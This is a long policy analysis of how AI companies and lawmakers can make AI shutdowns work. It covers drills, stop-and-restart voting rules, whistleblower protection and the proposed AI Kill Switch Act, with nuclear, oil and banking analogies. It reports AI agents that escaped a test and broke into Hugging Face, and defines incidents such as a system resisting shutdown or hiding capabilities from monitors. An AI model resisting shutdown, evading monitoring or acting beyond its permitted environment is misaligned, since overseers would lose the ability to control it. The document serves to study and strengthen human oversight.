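The regulator also failed to shut down the plant. An NRC inspector had received a photograph of rust and acid deposits on the lid in 2000, but did not recognise what they meant. The NRC had rated FirstEnergy a "good performer", so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. It had no written guidance for deciding when to close a plant. GAO found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC normally accepted.

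The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely because a shutdown would hurt FirstEnergy financially, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The commission's chairman sharply disputed this. If the inspector general was right, the money an operator would lose by shutting down can influence even officials who have no share in its profits.

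### Bonuses for low injury rates

A safety bonus can fail in a simpler way if employees stop reporting accidents. Suppose a crew of 20 will each receive $500 if nobody reports an injury for three months. A worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the crew $10,000. The worker may say nothing, and the company will then pay the bonus even though someone was hurt.

Many injuries go unreported even without such a bonus. Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed 98 industrial workers and found that over 85% had had work-related symptoms in the past year, and 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties because of them. But fewer than 5% had officially reported an injury or illness. Some feared reprisals, and managers said their goal of no reported injuries had created obstacles to reporting. Probst and colleagues (2008) compared official injury records with medical claims at 38 construction contractors.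 Contractors with a poor attitude to safety had failed to record 81% of the injuries they should have, compared with 47% for those with a better attitude.

The evidence that bonuses worsen the underreporting of injuries is weaker than many safety experts assume. In a 2012 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that 22% of US manufacturers ran schemes that rewarded workers for low injury rates. The GAO found only six studies of the effects of safety incentives. Two of them examined whether the schemes changed reporting, and neither found a relationship. The experts and industry officials it interviewed nevertheless thought that rewards for low injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries.

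Punishing injured workers may discourage injury reporting more than offering safety prizes does. Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) asked about 1,000 apprentice carpenters what happened at their sites when someone got hurt. Reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined injured workers, but there was little sign of a link between reporting and safety prizes. The carpenters described their own workplaces, and the researchers could not randomly assign them to different schemes, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the gap.

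An AI company should therefore worry at least as much about what happens to an engineer who reports a failed shutdown as about the size of the bonus. A failed shutdown would also be easier to hide than an injury, because an injured worker may need a doctor, whose bill an auditor can find, while a team that finds in a private test that its off switch is broken may leave no record outside the company.

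### Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking owners

From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of US nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. This made the owners' profits depend more on output, so the sales are a test of whether rewarding output always damages safety. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

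Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of changes across the whole industry. For example, if yearly accidents fell from two to one at the reactors sold and from two to 1.5 at the others, the method would estimate that the sale reduced accidents by 0.5 a year. Hausman also accounted for differences in reactor technology and size.

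After the sales, the reactors had fewer unplanned changes in power that signalled a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and less radiation exposure among employees. Hausman warned that these estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare. An earlier study by Davis and Wolfram found that output from the sold reactors also rose, by about 10 percentage points. Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed that increase with more years of data. The owners had apparently raised production without making their plants less safe.

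A later replication weakened the claim that safety improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors of data and method in studies of emergency shutdowns, and found a much smaller effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the issues they raised. Neither side found that the sales had made emergency shutdowns more common, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to the question of whether profit harms safety.

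The likely reason is that an unsafe reactor soon stops earning money. Suppose a reactor makes $600,000 a day above its running costs, and a safety fault would close it for 60 days. An independent owner would lose $36 million. A utility that could recover four-fifths of this from its customers would lose $7.2 million. Suppose also that each pays for its own maintenance. To be worthwhile, an extra $1 million of work would have to reduce the chance of the closure by about 3 percentage points for the independent owner and about 14 for the utility.

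In the two-task model, this means that measured output depends partly on safety:

*x = t₁ + st₂ + ε*

Here *s* is the output that an hour of safety work saves. The worker now earns *αs* for each hour spent on safety, so a stronger reward for output also gives them more reason to maintain the plant. If *s* is small, the worker will still neglect safety.

Hausman stressed that this depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that the owners' own incentives are inadequate because the law limits what they would pay after a catastrophe. The study could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. An owner about to close a plant permanently would have less reason to repair it. Davis-Besse shows that a regulator may hesitate to use its power, and that managers may not recognise a danger to their output.

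Another problem with using emergency shutdowns to measure danger is that their number can fall without the reactor becoming safer. An owner who loses $600,000 a day while a reactor is stopped has a reason to prevent malfunctions, but also a reason to discourage staff from stopping it when they are unsure. Fires and radiation exposure also fell at the reactors Hausman studied, which makes it less likely that discouraging staff explains the drop in shutdowns there. But an AI operator that treated every shutdown as a failure would give its engineers a reason not to shut systems down.

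For AI, *s* depends on the kind of danger. A company loses sales immediately when its model crashes, so it will pay to prevent crashes. But a model that helps criminals attack banks may keep earning money until a regulator, a court or worried customers intervene, so *s* is small for controls that protect only outsiders.

### How to measure a working AI shutdown

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel recommended that the company track leading indicators, which check whether safeguards work, as well as lagging indicators, which count past accidents. *Culture, Risk and Governance* (2019), a briefing from the chemical engineers' body IChemE, repeats that advice and warns that people may try to improve the measure instead of the system. An AI operator has no long history of shutdown failures to count, so it needs leading indicators, and it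 should assume that someone will try to manipulate them.

Unannounced drills are the most direct test. A manager could cheat by finding out the date and putting the best engineers on duty, or by running the drill on a spare copy of the system that is easier to stop. Volkswagen did something similar with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution only during them. The outsider who picks the date should also compare the staff rota on drill nights with the rota on other nights, and check that the drill stops part of the live system. If drills usually cut off only 1% of customers, occasional larger tests are still necessary, because a control that works for 1% may fail under full load.

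A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown is reliable. A shutdown that works nine times out of ten will pass four drills in a row 66% of the time. To be 95% confident that it fails less than one time in ten, the operator would need 29 successes in a row. That would take more than seven years with quarterly drills, but about seven months with weekly ones. Frequent drills that are small and cheap are therefore more informative than a large annual exercise, provided they use the same controls and staff as a real emergency.

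**Time to stop** is easy to compare between teams but also easy to under-report. A manager can start the clock when someone approves the shutdown, leaving out the hour the engineer spent trying to reach that person. The manager can also stop it when the engineer sends the command, although the agents may still be working. The tester should instead create the warning, start the clock at that moment, and stop it only when records outside the team's control, such as the cloud provider's usage meter or the bank's payment log, show that all activity has ended.

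Averages can also hide a serious failure. If nine drills take five minutes and the tenth takes four hours, the median is five minutes and the mean is under half an hour, but a four-hour delay in a real emergency might be disastrous. The operator should publish the slowest result and the share of drills that missed the limit. It should also count abandoned drills as failures, because otherwise a manager could cancel any drill that was going badly.

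Outside testers make both measures more credible, but an operator can choose lenient testers, restrict what they may examine or give them too little time. Auditors tested by Moore and colleagues were slightly more lenient towards a client, even an imaginary one. A regulator or an industry body could choose the testers instead, and the operator could pay for them through a common fund. A second team could check the testers' work by secretly disabling two of the system's twenty stop controls and seeing whether the testers notice.

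The US nuclear industry already has its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect its members' plants. Wolak and Taylor attribute the industry's relative success in managing risk partly to the institute's monitoring and the strong incentives it gives plants to reduce risk. Inspectors need skill as well as independence, as the photograph at Davis-Besse showed. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found that US nuclear regulators tended to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from their regional offices. Doubling inspectors' experience raised the plants' emergency-training scores by only 0.3 percentage points, but the researchers estimated that this corresponded to about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry.

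Testers also need to report to someone who does not run the product. IChemE notes that at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, each business unit's chief risk officer reported to the head of that unit, so problems tended to stay inside the unit instead of reaching the board.

**Reports of near misses** can reveal faults that no drill was designed to find. A near miss might be an agent that ignored its first stop command but obeyed the second, or an alarm sent to an engineer who had left the company. The number of reports is a bad basis for pay, because managers rewarded for few reports will discourage reporting, and rewarding them for many will lead staff to report trivial faults.

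A company could instead reward the share of known events that staff report. Suppose an auditor searches the system's logs and finds 40 failed or delayed stop commands, of which staff had reported 28. The score is 70%, and it doesn't depend on how many failures occurred. The manager can raise it only by reporting more of the events or by making the logs less complete. To detect incomplete logs, the auditor can trigger a few harmless failures and check that each one appears. Staff should also be able to report confidentially, because fear of discipline seems to suppress reports more reliably than a bonus does.

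Even with honest scores, managers will put their effort into whatever the drill tests. If the drill always ends in a full shutdown, a manager who wants the $200,000 bonus described earlier will have engineers rehearse that and let the milder controls decay. The tester can prevent this by varying the task without warning. Staff might have to cut an agent's network access one week, then block a group of customers or restore last month's version the next. The company should still reduce the manager's reward for sales, because no set of drills will cover every safeguard the manager could neglect.

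## Who should be able to stop a system, and who must approve a restart?

A drill can show that staff are able to shut a system down, but the company must also decide who can stop it on their own judgement in a real emergency and who must approve a restart. In many hazardous businesses, any one person may stop the work, but several people, or someone more senior, must approve a restart. This is because a needless stop costs money until someone reverses it, while a disaster is irreversible.

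### One person to stop, several to restart

Suppose five people watch over a system. Each spots a real danger 60% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, and none of them is influenced by the others. If at least *k* of them must call for a stop, the chance of a stop is

*P(stop) = Σ C(5, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = 5*

Here *p* is each person's chance of raising the alarm, which is 0.6 in a dangerous case and 0.05 in a safe one. *C(5, i)* is the number of ways to pick *i* people out of five.

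| People who must call for a stop | Dangerous cases stopped | Safe cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 23% |
| 2 | 91% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 8% | Almost none |

When any one of the five can stop the system, a danger gets through only if all of them miss it, which happens about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But they also stop the system needlessly in nearly a quarter of safe cases. Requiring three people to agree almost eliminates needless stops but lets through about a third of the dangers.

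Letting any one person stop a system costs the least when the company can check alarms quickly. The model that attackers could use against banks' payment systems earns $55 million a day. Suppose that 2% of the warnings about it are real, and that missing a real one leads to $100 billion of harm. If engineers can clear up a false alarm in one day, missed dangers and needless stops together cost an average of $33 million per warning when one person can stop the model, $175 million when two must agree, and $635 million when three must. If every false alarm instead takes the model off sale for 14 days, the one-person and two-person rules both cost about $191 million.

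The vote to restart is separate and takes place when the voters know more. Suppose a day of tests raises each person's chance of spotting a real danger to 90% and lowers the chance of a false alarm to 2%. If any one of the five could restart the system alone, someone would restart a dangerous system 41% of the time, because only one person has to miss the danger. If four of the five must agree that the system is safe, they would restart a dangerous one about once in 2,000 cases and approve a safe one on the first vote 99.6% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be safer still, but would leave about one in ten safe systems switched off.

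### What a shared boss does to the vote

These figures assume that the five people make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they all work for an executive who has promised customers a launch date, and that in half of all cases the pressure keeps everyone quiet. Under the one-person rule, they would then catch only 49% of dangers, fewer than the 60% that a single person with no such boss would catch.

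The group misses so many dangers because its members fall silent together. If each of the five kept quiet half the time but for separate reasons, such as a bad week or a private doubt, the group would still catch 83% of dangers. Adding five more people from the same department would raise the frightened group's catch only from 49% to 50%, while adding one outsider who spots 60% of dangers would raise it to 80%.

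Shares in the company have a similar effect. A serious warning just before a share sale threatens everyone's money, so the people who might object all become reluctant at the same moment. Paying them in cash would not fully solve this, since agents on fixed fees in the experiments by Moore and colleagues still favoured their own side. Shared information is also a problem, because if all five rely on one test and it misses the fault, their five approvals protect no better than one.

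An operator therefore benefits more from one person who reports to a different executive, owns no shares and runs separate tests than from a larger committee of colleagues. That person matters even more when the operator is deciding whether to restart the system, because the pressure on everyone else to approve grows with each day the system is off the market.

### Stop-work authority in oil, construction and car plants

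Industrial companies use the term "stop-work authority" for the rule that any one person can halt work. US regulators made it compulsory for offshore oil and gas operators in 2013. Anyone on a rig or platform who sees an imminent danger may halt the work. It resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on site decides that the danger has passed and records the decision in writing. Norwegian law goes further by letting a safety representative elected by the workers halt dangerous work until the state inspectorate decides whether it can continue. The representative is not liable for what the stop costs the employer.

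Workers often don't use this authority when they see danger. More than 2,600 employees surveyed in 2010 by the RAD Group, a US consultancy, reported stepping in for only about two in five of the unsafe acts and conditions they noticed. A common reason for saying nothing was that they expected the other person to become angry or defensive. The consultancy sells training in these conversations, so it benefits from a low figure, but people are more likely to overstate than understate how often they step in, so the true rate may be lower.

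Fear of the employer also deters people. In a survey by the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, 47% of construction workers said that employees were afraid to report safety problems, and 58% thought safety came second to finishing the job. Weber and colleagues' 2018 study of stop-work decisions takes its title from the remark "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done."

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority. A few weeks before the explosion, consultants surveyed them for Transocean, and 46% of those who answered thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the national commission that investigated the disaster. Fear may not have decided the outcome, though, because people who believe there is no danger have no reason to stop work, even if they feel free to. On the last day, the crew and BP's representatives ran a pressure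 test whose result meant the well was not sealed, but they talked themselves into a harmless explanation.

Car workers will use a stop constantly if it causes little disruption and is a normal part of the job. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line halts only if the two of them cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. The BBC reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. This comparison rests on one news report about two plants, and most pulls concern faulty parts, not danger to life, but the gap is too large to be explained by the quality of the cars alone.

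An AI operator could copy the cord by making the first alarm trigger a mild intervention. For example, one engineer's alarm might immediately cut off an agent's access to payments and call a second engineer. A full shutdown would follow if the two had not explained the fault within half an hour. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts in its own research resembles this. Raising small alarms every week also draws less attention to an engineer than raising a single enormous one in a career.

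### Making one manager answerable

When many people have the power to stop a system, each of them can assume someone else will do it. Britain's Senior Managers Regime deals with the same problem in banking by making a named person answerable for each part of the business. It began for banks in March 2016 and covered most of the financial industry by the end of 2019.

Regulators must approve a bank's senior managers before they take the job, and the bank files a statement of each manager's responsibilities. If the bank then breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The regulators must prove that the manager failed to take those steps. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

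The most useful case for AI is the launch of a new computer system at the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to the system before it was ready, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble reaching their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not obtained enough assurance that the contractor running the new system was prepared. His fine was less than a fifth of 1% of the bank's and came five years after the launch. It was a weak financial threat, although a public finding against a named person probably also hurts their career.

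Most of the evidence that the regime changes behaviour is opinion. When the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed it in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought it had improved individual conduct. But they were answering their own regulator, and there was no similar group of British banks outside the regime to compare them with. Banks were also adjusting to new bonus and capital rules in the same years. Regulators have fined very few senior managers, which could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that cases are hard to prove.

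An operator could adopt the part of the regime that does not depend on fines, which is the written statement of who is responsible for what. One executive would be responsible for the ability to stop each major model, including the drills, the night rota and the list of people with authority. This would help only if that executive is answerable for failing to stop a model or restarting it too early, and is protected from blame for stopping it in good faith. Otherwise the executive would have a reason to keep the system running, as other managers do.

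### Who decides at AI companies now

Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice contains the clearest separation of roles, dividing responsibility for serious risks into four parts. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how well the company manages those risks and conducts the risk assessments. An internal auditor or similar party checks whether the company's risk management is adequate, and a board committee oversees it.

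A company that adopts the whole arrangement is presumed to comply with the measure. One condition is that the executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for research or product development. This partly meets the need for an outsider shown in the voting example, because at least one senior executive is not responsible for the launch. But the risk officer can still report to the same chief executive and hold the same shares as those who are. Smaller companies need only give the monitoring job to one executive, who may have other duties. Measure 8.2 also requires boards to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An evaluator cannot run separate tests without these resources.

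Measure 8.1 assigns responsibilities but no power to halt a system, so a company could comply with it and still let no one below the chief executive take a model offline.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the final judgement on risk to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Sharma explains that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the risk report if the company wants to go ahead mainly because its own systems add little to the danger that other companies' AI already poses. Requiring extra approval in this case is sensible, since every company in a race can make the same argument.

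The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, although one seat needs extra approval and the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust. Outside shareholders will find it hard to enforce the trust's terms. To sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep that stake until the case ends. With Anthropic worth about $1 trillion, that stake would be roughly $100 billion of shares if every share carried equal votes. The trustees, the company and the holder of a special founders' share can enforce the agreement separately. Sharma advises investors to ask how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust.

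Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews dangerous capabilities and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. When OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its non-profit foundation could halt a release. The committee's chair was not to sit on the board of the business, which gives the chair some of the independence that the other decision-makers lack.

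The weak point is the middle step, where the chief executive decides alone. Suppose the chief executive is as good a judge as each of the five people in the restart example, and so misses a real danger 10% of the time. Unless the board steps in, 10% of dangerous models would then go ahead, compared with one in 2,000 when four of five people must agree to a restart. The board can correct this only if it learns of the dispute in time, and even then its decision may not hold. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 undoubtedly had the legal authority to do so, but their decision was reversed within a week.

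Once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require the appropriate committee to approve the case that the model is safe before general release. These committees include a council on the safety of highly capable AI and another on responsibility and safety. Several approvers are better than one if they think independently, but the framework does not name the people who would be responsible for a bad decision.

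### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers to AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia committed themselves to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use;
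- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff repair the faults they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the companies again, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment on board committees is weaker: each company will only "aim" to have one meet by the end of January to review compliance. As Stan (2026) points out in *White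 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The four layers resemble Measure 8.1 and have the same gap. The board committee must make sure that the company fixes the faults the auditors find, but the accord's four commitments don't specify who may switch a model off in the meantime or who must approve a restart. A company could fill the gap itself by adding two sentences to the auditor's contract, one letting the auditor require a pause of a few days and the other requiring the board committee's consent to end it early.

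### Sign first, then release

Sharma sets out a test of whether a company's power to pause is real. The board should specify in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers one, what has to change before a restart, and who can authorise an override. Any override should be signed and explained before release, since the CEO "should not be able to proceed first and explain later."

The order matters because people write different reasons once they know the result. No one bothers to explain a risky launch that went well, and after one that went badly, the decision-maker can sincerely remember having had fewer doubts. A record made beforehand shows what the decision-maker knew and which objections they rejected. If OpenAI had followed such a rule in April 2025, someone would have had to write down why users' favourable reaction to the GPT-4o update mattered more than the testers' unease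 about it. That might not have stopped the release, but it would have made one person consider the question directly.

Signing an override takes little effort, and an executive who signs twenty a year will stop reading them. Sharma therefore adds that the responsible board committee should hear promptly when management bypasses a safeguard, and should require a plan to correct what went wrong. A company can also report the number of overrides to its auditor. An override that restarts a system somebody has stopped should need as many signatures as any other restart, because otherwise a determined executive could avoid this requirement by calling every restart an override.

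### When stopping does harm

The voting example also provides an argument against the one-person rule. If only 2% of warnings are real, eleven of every twelve stops will be needless. Customers will complain, engineers will lose patience, and managers will look for ways to take back the power to stop the system. Some needless stops will do more serious harm, for instance if a hospital has to postpone operations.

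Japan's nuclear industry shows how much harm a slow restart can do. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the country shut its reactors, and most stayed closed for years pending new safety approvals and local consent. Electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from cold in Japan's largest cities between 2011 and 2014. The estimate does not subtract deaths from any accidents that the closures prevented, and nobody knows how many there would have been. Still, it is a strong reason not to assume that keeping a system off is harmless.

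None of this is a reason to make the first stop harder, because most of the deaths in that estimate depend on how long the reactors stayed shut, not on how quickly operators shut them. The remedy is to limit what one person can do and for how long. One engineer might be allowed to contain a system or shut it down for a day, but a longer shutdown would need others' agreement. Customers who cannot do without the system would move to a backup or an earlier version.

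The reviewers should also have a one-day deadline. If they miss it, the decision should pass to the board committee. The system should not restart automatically at the deadline, because then anyone who wanted it back on would only need to delay the review.

These limits also reduce the danger of abuse. An employee who had bet against the company's shares, or a hacker who had stolen an engineer's password, could do much less damage with a one-day pause that several people review the next morning than with a button that cuts off every customer indefinitely. Airlines, banks and hospitals that depend on a model would have good reason to demand these limits before accepting a one-person rule.

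### When people lose their jobs

The other objection is that a right to stop a system means little if people who exercise it, or who warn that someone should, lose their jobs. Three dismissals at OpenAI have raised this concern. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Sinkewicz (2026) reported on 1 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that the company accused the three of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

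OpenAI says that the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it could no longer trust them. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but gave few details of what each had done.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of an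 access error by OpenAI, and reported it within minutes. Wang's account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three people who help AI whistleblowers and side with the researchers.

Outsiders cannot settle this. Both versions could be partly true, because a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work. A company that handles dangerous capabilities needs such rules. According to public accounts, none of the three had tried to stop a system, so the case does not show that OpenAI punishes people for doing so.

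The dismissals can discourage other employees from giving warnings, even if OpenAI was entirely right to dismiss all three. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their removal had chilled a culture of open disagreement. An employee deciding whether to raise an alarm does not know the real reason for the dismissals either, and has to guess the risk. If the news raises the evaluator's estimate of the chance of dismissal by five percentage points, the expected cost of a warning rises by $430,000, which is 5% of the evaluator's $8.6 million in unvested shares.

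The law protects some warnings but would probably not have covered these conversations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish staff who assess serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The EU Code's example of good practice covers information that staff give to "competent authorities". A private evaluator such as METR is neither an authority nor a colleague. The accord requires companies to give outside evaluators a larger role, so more of the important conversations will fall outside these protections.

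An operator could close much of this gap by contract. It can write down which outsiders each evaluator may speak to and about what, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed. It can also promise that, for a year after someone stops a system or gives a formal warning, only the independent board committee may approve that person's dismissal, and that their shares will keep vesting until the committee decides. If the company has good grounds for the dismissal, the committee will approve it, and the promise will have cost the company a few weeks' pay. The committee should see all the evidence, including what the company cannot publish.

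Protection also has to bind senior executives. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters criticising a colleague he had recruited. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 and the bank cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. Staff at Barclays could conclude that regulators would act against a chief executive who tried to identify a whistleblower, but that he could still remain in charge.

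## Can fines make a missing or unused off switch too expensive?

An operator has little commercial reason to let its engineers stop a system, or to protect them when they do, if stopping the system costs more than keeping it running. Lawmakers can change this by fining operators that lack a working shutdown mechanism or refuse to use one. The most developed US proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

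### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The House of Representatives bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers an operator that offers such a system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts purely personal, academic or non-commercial uses.

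The revenue test could exempt the newest models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, Anthropic would have had no duty under the bill to keep an off switch for Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. If it applies to all of a company's large models together, the duty would have begun immediately. The Department of Homeland Security could clarify which reading applies, because the bill requires it to update these definitions every year.

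Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require operators to maintain the ability to:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

Operators would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. An incident is covered if a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It is also covered if a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.

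After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the operator to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The operator would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The operator could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

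An operator that broke the rules, for example by lacking a required capability, could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Trivial violations and technical defects would not count if the operator corrected them within 30 days of discovering them.

Incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or "other structured testing" would not count either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the event that prompted it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs, so the break-in arguably falls outside that definition. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI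 could still reasonably claim the exemption. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exemption once a system reaches computers outside the test.

In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where their chances may be better because Democrats will control the House.

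### The fine for having no working switch

A fine of $2 million a day comes to $730 million a year. In the earlier example, maintaining and testing an off switch cost $10 million a year, so maintenance would be cheaper if the chance of paying the full fine were above about 1.4%. If the department usually charged a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be about 14%. In both cases, the fine gives an operator a reason to maintain a switch it does not intend to use. A penalty for defying an order gives a much weaker reason, because orders are rare.

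The weakness is detection. The bill does not require drills, and it requires an inspection only after a shutdown order. The department could investigate at other times, but it would need a reason to.

The 30-day correction period may even discourage testing, because it begins when the operator discovers the defect. An operator that never tests its off switch might first discover a fault during an emergency, repair it within 30 days and pay no fine. An operator that drills every week gets the same 30 days but also pays for the drills. Congress could fix this by limiting the correction period to faults that an operator finds in a scheduled drill and reports. Staff could then report a failed drill without exposing the company to a fine, and operators that skipped drills would not have that protection.

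### The fine for refusing to use it

The larger fine, $20 million a day, is about 11% of the $183 million a day that Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. In the example of the bank payment systems, the operator was $570 million better off leaving its model on sale for 14 days. Defying an order for that long would cost it $280 million in fines, so it would still be $290 million better off. The fine would have to be about $41 million a day for the operator to do equally well by stopping. A fine of $20 million a day is large enough only for a model that earns less than about $34 million a day.

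The fine would still make the operator somewhat more careful, because the operator would gain by stopping once the chance of an attack passed 4.9%, instead of 7.7% without the fine.

In that example, however, the Secretary could not issue an order, because the bill allows one only when a covered incident "has occurred", and nobody has yet used the weakness the engineers found. After a first attack, the chance of another might be well above 7.7%, and the operator would then have its own financial reason to stop. The fine would therefore matter most when an incident has happened and the operator thinks another is unlikely. Congress could instead allow orders when there is evidence of a credible risk, a phrase the bill already uses to describe which controls the department should consider requiring.

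Court orders could make a missing or unused off switch too expensive, even though the fine cannot. The bill would let the department ask the Attorney General to sue an operator that has broken the law or is about to. A judge could then order the shutdown and punish disobedience as contempt of court, with fines that rise until the company complies. In February 2023 a federal judge imposed rising contempt fines on Twitter, which had missed a deadline to hand over data from Donald Trump's account. The fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, and Twitter complied after three days, owing $350,000.

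The operator in the example gains about $41 million for each day it keeps the model on sale. A fine that started at $50,000 and doubled daily would exceed that gain on the eleventh day, and one that started at $20 million would exceed it on the third. A company that earns enough can always afford a fixed daily fine, however large. A judge can also jail the executives responsible until they obey, which gives them a personal reason to stop the system.

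An operator is unlikely to defy an order openly. Anthropic obeyed the export-control order of June 2026 although it disputed the reasons, and wilfully violating US export controls can be a crime. Delay is more likely. The bill requires an operator to take several steps "as soon as practicable", and the operator's lawyers could argue for days about which action is proportionate while the model earned $55 million a day. The $20 million fine would make such arguments more expensive. But the department could impose it only after a hearing and would have to consider whether the operator had acted in good faith, so a company with a plausible excuse might expect to pay far less.

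### Duties to stop in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act contains duties to stop AI systems, but the most direct ones do not yet apply. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, so that the people overseeing them can stop them with a button or something similar. Article 26 requires businesses that use such systems to suspend them if they have reason to think them dangerous. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in 2026. They will apply from December 2027 to most kinds of system and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

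Perez points out that under Article 26 the business itself decides whether the danger is great enough to require it to stop. It therefore makes that decision even when stopping would lose it money. No public authority can press the stop button that Article 14 requires, although national authorities can order a company to withdraw or disable a dangerous system under a separate part of the Act.

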